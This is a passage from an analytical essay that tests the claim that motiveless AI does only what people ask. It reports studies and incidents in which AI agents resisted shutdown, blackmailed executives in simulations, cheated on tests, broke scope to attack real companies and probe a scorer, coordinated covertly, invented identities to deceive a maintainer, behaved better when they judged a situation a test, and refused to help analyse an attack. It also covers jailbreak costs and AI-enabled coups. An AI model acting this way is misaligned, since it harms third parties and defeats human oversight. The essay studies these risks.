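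*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides some direct evidence for this reading. It describes a method for estimating which training texts contributed most to a particular answer. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to an early version of their assistant, which sometimes answered questions about paperclips and superintelligence in the voice of a hostile machine. In the larger model they examined, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. The model had apparently learned how a dangerous AI talks from people who were warning about one. The researchers add that role play is compatible with many underlying mechanisms.

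The role-play reading supports step 1 of the no-motive argument more than step 2. Users do not fully control which character appears, and an agent with a working email account sends real emails when it plays a blackmailer. Häggström made a similar point about his "z-desires", which have the same effects as real desires.

If models adopted whatever role each prompt suggested, their preferences should change from one question to the next. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between outcomes and checked whether a single scale of values, called a utility function, could explain the choices.

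Choices need not fit a consistent scale, since someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular like this, so tossing a coin for every pair among 20 outcomes would produce circles in about 285 of the 1,140 possible groups of three. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices could be fitted to a consistent scale, and that the fit was closer for more capable models. They conclude that models develop value systems of their own, and that correcting outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

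That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The models were only answering questions, and their answers had no consequences. Making them choose also produces a ranking where they might otherwise have declined to give one. Fictional characters can have consistent preferences too. Sherlock Holmes will prefer an unusual crime to a dull one in any story. The result is better evidence that a model has a default character than that it has wants of its own. But a consistent character could matter as much for safety as a want, provided it also guides what the model does.

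### Three explanations

An agent that does something harmful that nobody requested may have a motive of its own. No experiment can detect a felt want, but experiments can look for a standing goal, such as staying in operation, that the agent would pursue whatever its task. The agent may instead have only the goal people gave it, and overstep a limit because finishing the task outweighs respecting that limit. Or its instructions may have been unclear, contradictory or false, and it was obeying them as well as it could.

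These explanations make different predictions:

| | Goal of its own | Assigned task pursued too far | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People remove the task | The behaviour continues | It stops | It stops |
| People state the limit clearly | It continues, perhaps less often | It becomes rarer or stops | It stops |
| The agent recognizes the limit before acting | Possible | Typical | Hard to explain |

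The second row is easy to misread because a clearer prompt may remove a misunderstanding or may just give more weight to a limit that the model had already recognized. Similarly, if people stop parking in front of a fire station after somebody puts up a larger sign that mentions a fine, it doesn't follow that they had misunderstood the old sign.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of 16 models in simulated companies, where they could read company email and act without asking anyone. VentureBeat reports that models from every major provider sometimes blackmailed executives or leaked defence blueprints, and that in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a death. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that a man plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose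 him, with blackmail rates as high as 96 percent.

The researchers did not ask the models to blackmail anyone, but they had removed most of the alternatives. Fortune (2025) quotes their caveat that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from all developers behaved this way in at least some cases when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The 96 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside an experiment.

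Ambiguity does not explain the results well, because the behaviour continued in some runs when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Some models also resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, which looks more like a goal of staying in operation. Role-play could also explain this, because the scenario resembles a thriller, with an illicit affair, a ruthless company and a computer about to be switched off, and a model that has learned from thrillers may continue the story in the same way.

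In one of Anthropic's checks, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If the model had been role-playing to give the experimenters the drama they seemed to want, it should have blackmailed more often in the runs it called a test. But writing "this is a test" could be how a model drops out of character, so the check rules out only the crudest form of the role-play explanation. The result also raises a worrying possibility for testers, that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test than it does elsewhere.

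Tests on newer models suggest that their behaviour depends a good deal on how the task is worded. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of prompts that stress how important it is for a model to achieve its goal. Without such language, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that businesses almost never write such prompts. This fits the explanation that the models were taking an assigned task too far, because the behaviour depended on how strongly the prompt stressed the goal.

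### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple questions. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the questions.

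Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler cause and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's shutdown test. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the model's resistance as a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance stopped. A one-week replication by BlueDot did not settle whether it would return with higher stakes or a shutdown disguised as a system fault.

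Palisade's strictest prompt said that the model must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly lowered resistance but did not eliminate it, and that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not fully explain the resistance. Schlatter and colleagues also found that, contrary to what a developer would expect, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules.

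Ambiguity may explain Gemini's behaviour, but it can hardly explain Grok's. Grok's behaviour doesn't establish a survival drive either, because every trial contained an unfinished task. Omohundro's chess robot would do the same so that it could play its next game. More trials of the original kind can't show whether a model is acting to finish its task or to survive. That would take trials in which the task has been removed.

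*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, accepts that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The critique is right that it is a much stronger claim to predict that future systems will resist when the consequence would be an existential catastrophe. However, Step 2 is the claim that a machine without motives does only what people ask, and a model that disables an off switch during a quiz is already a counterexample.

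Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect one another. In one scenario, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model with which it had a history of good interactions. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task. If so, neither unclear instructions nor placing too much value on a task explains the behaviour well. Role play might explain it better, since models learn from human writing, which contains many stories of people saving their friends.

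### Chimpanzees and cheating rates

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who raised a chimpanzee called Nim in the 1970s, at first thought Nim had learned to form sentences in sign language. After studying videotapes of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee had mostly been responding to cues from the teachers. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming" risks repeating the mistakes of that period. They say that ape-language researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

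The warning matters because Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models. It applies well to some of Anthropic's language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says the harmful acts in the simulated companies came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". The researchers had text in which a model set out a strategy before acting on it. That is worth knowing, but the phrase suggests a person making up their mind.

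The complaint about anecdotes applies less to a study that counts how often something happens under fixed rules, and AISI has since published one. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The definition makes no assumption about intent. The tasks were hacking exercises in simulated environments, and no prompt encouraged cheating. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

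More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that was not the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. The mix of methods varied widely between models.

This counts against the inference in step 2. If doing only what people ask followed from being a language model, or from having no motives, none of the five would have cheated. And if AISI is right about training, developers achieve obedience to varying degrees.

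AISI's study also shows why the cause of the cheating is hard to determine. When researchers asked models about runs where they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Such reasoning is good evidence that the model did not misunderstand, but its absence proves little. DeepMind's interpretation of Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown test has the same weakness, although the researchers confirmed their explanation by changing the prompt.

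### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports a case from April in which researchers placed a model in a restricted environment and instructed it to try to get out. It did, and it messaged a researcher to say so. Because the researchers had asked for the escape, it differs from one that an agent makes in pursuit of another goal. The model went beyond its instructions only afterwards, when it published details of its actions online.

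In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, or "flag", as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no way to talk to one another. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had gone looking for the answers.

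Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then examined the incident on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of opening the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the practice target. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and received full marks.

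Nobody asked the agents to carry out the intrusion, and their reasoning makes it unlikely that they misunderstood what was allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case of an agent judging the attack to be part of the task. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. At least one refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

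In this case the task clearly mattered. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join in. These patterns are what one would expect if the models were pursuing an assigned task too far, after training that had rewarded them for finding another way when the proper one was blocked.

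OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. In this case, the added safeguards seem to work on agents that could already understand the original instructions. But safeguards can block useful requests. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack. They refused because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

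METR's investigators had six days on site and well over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators caught late, and probably others that nobody caught. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. These limitations don't cast doubt on whether the attack happened, but they make the counts of what motivated it approximate.

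### A false instruction and a fake identity

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models gained unauthorized access to a total of three real organizations. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a flag. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

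At first, the agents attacked real systems because people had given them a false instruction. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the agents attacked the real company. In another, the agent published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Most of the evidence it published fits that description, though Anthropic has obvious reasons to prefer it.

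The models' behaviour after the evidence changed is more revealing. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Ambiguity about what was real explains how all these runs began, but it doesn't explain the end of the Opus runs very well. Anthropic points out that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's behaviour may not show progress.

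AISI had its own incident the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise, so they did not need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

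Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Nobody had specifically told it not to either, though a human contractor would hardly need a written rule against inventing colleagues. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, but this doesn't fully explain the deception, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI could not establish how far the agents believed the people they were deceiving were part of a test. It attributes the deception to persistence with the task, which is the most likely of the three explanations on the published evidence.

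### Agents that gave up their own runs

One part of the Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly with any of the above. Agents on the message board asked for volunteers to run experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own chances of success. Some agents agreed to end their own runs or risk losing their targets so that others could learn from the result. One of them, which still had a very large budget, concluded after some pressure from the others that the "sacrifice" was rational.

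An agent with a strong goal of staying in operation should have refused to volunteer, and so should one that cared only about its own assignment. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose by volunteering. But METR also found that agents routinely shared discoveries when doing so didn't help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they were doing it to help their peers.

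OpenAI attributes this to training. It trains models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and thinks they continued trying to cooperate when the tool was absent. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised their own channels, and further training reinforced this. If that is right, the agents had acquired a goal that nobody gave them for this test and that sometimes outweighed their assigned one. It was a goal of their own in the functional sense used here, though it came from ordinary training. The behavior also resembles what Gemini 3 Flash did for another model in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests.

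The agents may simply have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Of the 100 agents in METR's analysis, a quarter had joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them to it. Following such messages would be a form of obedience, but step 2 says that a machine does only what *people* ask, and these requests came from other machines.

### Step 2 after the tests

A defender of step 2 can still point out that each of these agents started work because a person gave it a task. Step 2 even holds where the agent acted on a false instruction, as in the early part of the Anthropic incidents. But the damage in those cases counts against step 3, because an obedient machine harmed people who had nothing to do with the request.

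People had trained the agents' behavior into them, as Samuel might have added, but OpenAI did not know what it had put in until it went back through the records. The Hugging Face agents recognized the limits of their assignment and went past them, and no one has to suppose that they wanted anything to explain this. Step 1 may therefore be true of them, but Step 2 does not follow from it.

A careful developer can instead offer a low rate of cheating, but even a low rate adds up over many tasks. Suppose an agent cheated in 1 percent of runs, far less often than GPT-5.4 did in AISI's tests. If a company ran 500 tasks and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one involved cheating would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Ordinary office work gives an agent fewer opportunities to cheat than a hacking exercise does, so the rate there may be lower, but a large company could run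 far more than 500 tasks.

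## Altman's "gentle singularity": harm from machines that obey

If developers could bring an agent's rate of cheating down to zero, machines would do only what people ask. Step 2 of the no-motive argument would then hold in practice, even though it doesn't follow from step 1. Sam Altman assumes something close to this in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he describes a future in which people first make AI do what they really want, then share it widely, and find the change "impressive but manageable".

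### What Altman predicted, and what he added in 2026

Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had started. He thought 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could produce new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do useful work in the real world. The forecast for 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. He expects intelligence and energy to become so abundant in the 2030s that they stop limiting progress, but he thinks people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

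The essay allows for faster growth. AI already helps with AI research, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If the first million humanoid robots could run mines, trucks and factories, they could build more robots and chip plants, which would remove some of the bottlenecks Thorstad cites in arguing that growth will be slow. But Altman expects progress to follow a smooth curve, with each wonder soon becoming routine, so most of what he describes is a weak singularity.

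In his essay, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and warns that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm across hundreds of millions of users. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people have read the essay, but isn't quite fair when it sums up the thesis as AI being "all upside". Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman writes as if things would turn out fine by default.

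Altman thinks a good outcome depends on two steps. The first is to solve alignment, which he defines as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He also mentions good governance, in brackets.

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Such a feed works against its users while doing what the company running it wants. Altman's first step is therefore much harder than obedience, because it requires machines to serve everybody's considered wishes at once, while the no-motive argument implies only that they will follow orders.

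During 2026 Altman talked more about who would give AI its orders. According to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi in February that nobody should accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer". In April he wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that power through superintelligence would either be held by a handful of companies or be decentralized among people. He preferred the second, but could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of its users' freedom to make society more resilient. Infobae's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, afirma que “el temor y la ansiedad* (2026) reports a blog post in which he called fear of AI justified and said he wanted to share the technology so that nobody would have "the ring", as in Tolkien.

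The largest change came on 30 November, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman's 2025 plan had no such limit once alignment was solved. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he admits that supporting limits is not a natural position for him.

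OpenAI has not said what the limits should be, though it suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It would benefit if competitors accepted the same restrictions, since it says its own pause in September was costly. But the reason it gives is a good one. People can still approve or reject a machine's proposal when they can't understand it, but their approval no longer protects them much.

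Others still treat obedience as the main question. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Brian Jackson, who pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to complete a task people had assigned, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson cares most about whether AI systems stay in line with human intentions. But people have different intentions, and some are harmful.

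### Break-ins to order

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find, and its protections were stronger. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in.

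Two OpenAI models solved a cybersecurity simulation in which testers gave them a goal and control of the research department's computers, but no instructions for reaching the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

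Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these models did just what people had asked, so the result shows how much damage somebody could do with an obedient machine. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, since a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre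 warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

Anyone who wanted to use such a model for a crime would first have to get past its safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use them, and gives only vetted users access to its strongest security tools.

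Such defences have improved. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) had once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, about 40 times as long. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

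Those hours are less reassuring than they sound because a "universal" jailbreak works on many different requests. If finding one takes seven hours and it then works for 10,000 harmful requests before the company fixes the flaw, the search adds about two and a half seconds per request.

Having more users also makes it harder for safeguards to prevent all misuse. If a service has a billion users and one in a million wants help with a serious crime, a thousand people will ask. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of them still let ten through, and anyone whose request fails can reword it and try again.

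Companies also can't enforce safeguards on a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match closed models' more recent jumps in performance. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may offer some protection. AISI found this effective in tests on open models of proteins, but users might undo it with further training.

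The safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers, perhaps by half a year if the gap stays as it is. Defenders can use that time to run the same models on their own systems, but the delay helps only if they repair the flaws they find before an attacker exploits them. Haigh's centre now tells organizations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Armies and offices that cannot refuse

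Safeguards protect the public from a company's customers. They give much less protection from the people who run the company, or from a government that controls it, because they decide what the safeguards forbid.

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, police to clear the streets, and officials to pass on orders and pay salaries. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt can fail. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

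Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, each of whom would carry it out with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the order gets through with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If 15 of them are replaced with machines that always obey, the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and if all 20 are replaced, the order is certain to get through.

Real officials watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and refusing is much easier once a few others have done it. Machines could behave even more alike. If an army's systems are all copies of one model, they will tend to respond the same way to the same order, so whoever trains that model largely decides whether the whole army refuses.

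Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The head of an AI company could train AI systems to have a secret loyalty that the army's security tests fail to detect. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could oppose the group.

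Having no motives makes this danger worse. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because he has a conscience, has a sister among the protesters, or fears standing trial later. These are all motives in the sense used here, and a machine without them that simply follows orders will fire. People could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and probably should, but those systems would no longer do whatever their commander asks. Somebody would also have to decide which orders are illegal, and a government planning a coup would want to make that decision itself.

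A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* objects that the plotters would be taking an enormous risk. They would have to trust machines to seize power and then hand it over, with few people left who could keep those machines in check. If the machines had other goals, they would end up in charge. This is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate as long as AI systems are unreliable. Progress in alignment would weaken that reason, because machines that reliably obey would make a coup safer for the people planning it.

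*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: loss of control to AI, and the concentration of power in one person, company or country. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him saying that humanity might cede control "intentionally or accidentally". An accidental loss of control would not require a coup or anyone who wants power.

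### From a dispatcher's desk to the treasury

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilization through a long series of reasonable decisions, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Economies, cultures and states now serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper contends that it matters more that these systems can't run without human work and thought. As machines replace both, there will be less pressure on these systems to give people what they want.

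People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sums were worth doing. A machine that can also judge that leaves people less work to move on to, and people without wages have less influence on what the economy produces.

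Culture has depended on people too. An ideology or fashion spreads only if people adopt it, so one that ruins its followers eventually stops spreading. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, which weakens this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm. A greater worry is that companies will supply companions, news and entertainment so well suited to each user that people influence one another less.

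States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocratic governments reasons to educate their people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Their main evidence for what happens when states need their citizens less comes from "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics.

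An invented case shows how the economy and the state are connected. A freight company lets an AI system assign its trucks and set its prices. The system is cheaper than the dispatchers and makes fewer mistakes, so the decision is sensible. Competitors must do the same or lose their customers. When this has happened in most industries, the country is twice as rich, but much less of its income goes to wages. All income is taxed at 30 percent, and the state now makes payments to the people who used to live on their wages:

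| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 54 |
| Payments from the state to workers | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 44 |
| Money left for public services | 30 | 30 |

The workers are slightly better off, and public services have as much money as before. But the workers now provide only 10 percent of the state's revenue, down from 60 percent, so a general strike or a refusal to pay taxes has lost most of its force. More than two thirds of their income also comes from a payment the government could reduce. Without that payment they would have 14, a third of what they once had.

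Every machine in this story obeyed, and nobody asked for harm. The payments solved the economic problem by making people rely more on the state just as it came to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues think attempts to protect one part of society will often shift the burden to another in this way. The companies would also have 126 left after tax, and they could spend some of it lobbying against any law that slowed the process.

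So far the workers have lost bargaining power but not their standard of living. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and some people might accept it in exchange for a comfortable life. In the more extreme version, machines and their owners outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford the necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Basic needs go unmet only if the payments stop or fall behind prices, which depends more on politics than on technology.

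### How people would notice

Job losses alone would be an uncertain sign that this process had begun. Altman expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. If the new work pays as well, they keep their leverage. The share of national income that goes to wages would be a better sign. If it fell far below its usual 60 percent and stayed there, workers would be losing leverage even if nearly all of them still had jobs.

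Rising wages would not rule the process out, though. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model in which machines take over tasks one by one until people have none left. Wages rise at first, because better machines can make human work more valuable while some tasks still need people. They then collapse before automation is complete, so falling wages might be a late warning.

They also suggest measuring people's influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. In politics, they would track how complex legislation becomes, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand it.

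### Slow adoption and honest advisers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines to take over work much more slowly than the technology's progress suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. For example, a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and advises governments to improve resilience and help AI spread.

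The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments can strengthen resilience without restricting what companies release, but concedes that governments have been reluctant to fund it. Altman gives two examples of such measures in his April principles: medical countermeasures that work against any new pathogen, and using AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

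Slow adoption is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to lose their influence within a few years. Hospitals, courts and tax offices change slowly, and each delay gives voters time to notice what is happening. Slow adoption is a weaker reply to misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a company doesn't need a regulator's approval and can put up with a tool that often fails. And if the competitive pressure continues, the freight company's decision still leads to the same outcome, though it might take 40 years instead of 10.

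*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment would reduce what people could buy and might well bring to power governments that slowed the technology down. But this would remove the danger only if progress stopped early or for good. A pause after most work had moved to machines would leave people in the position shown in the right-hand column of the table.

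There are also reasons to doubt that people have rights only because the state needs their work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries pay less tax than workers and can't usefully go on strike, yet politicians take care not to offend them, because they vote. Strong institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them. But both examples come from states that still rely on people for most other things, including policing and fighting.

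Another reply assumes that machines obey. If they really serve their users, people can ask them whether the country is drifting towards a future nobody wants, and the machines will answer honestly and suggest what to do. They might even bargain on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest such AI "delegates".

Advice that is good for each person may not be good for everybody. Imagine a thousand companies, each of which gains 10 by handing its decisions to AI, while each handover costs all the companies together 15, divided equally. Each company bears only 0.015 of the cost it causes, but if all of them hand over their decisions, each gains 10, loses 15, and ends up 5 worse off than if none had. An honest adviser would tell a company that everyone would be better off if nobody made the change, but that it should make the change anyway, because if it held out alone it would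 end up almost 15 worse off instead of 5.

The companies need an agreement that binds them all, and obedient machines could help draft one and detect cheating. This makes the problem easier than similar ones in the past, when nobody understood the whole situation in time. But people would still have to want the agreement and enforce it, even against those who profit from the present arrangement and have capable machines of their own. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the drift, but they believe people can still intervene. Honest machines would help but would not be enough.

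### The conflict inside step 4

Step 4 of the no-motive argument is that people can prevent harmful requests. They can stop ordinary customers' harmful requests most of the time, and do so better than they could two years ago. But a serious attack may need only one request to get through, and the methods that work best against customers, such as closed models, vetted users and constant monitoring, give more power to whoever runs the system. Sharing the technology widely, as Altman recommends, makes a monopoly of power less likely but gives more people the means to do harm. Scribner reports that in September Altman described a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control. The risk of misuse by everyone else makes that path harder to follow.

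Institutions can make this kind of harm less likely. Several companies can hold comparable models, so that none has a decisive advantage. Courts and legislatures can have their own experts examine the systems that the army and the police use. Laws can require people in more than one office to sign certain orders. These measures all take time and money, and a government or company in a race will be tempted to drop them, for the reasons Vinge gave in 1993.

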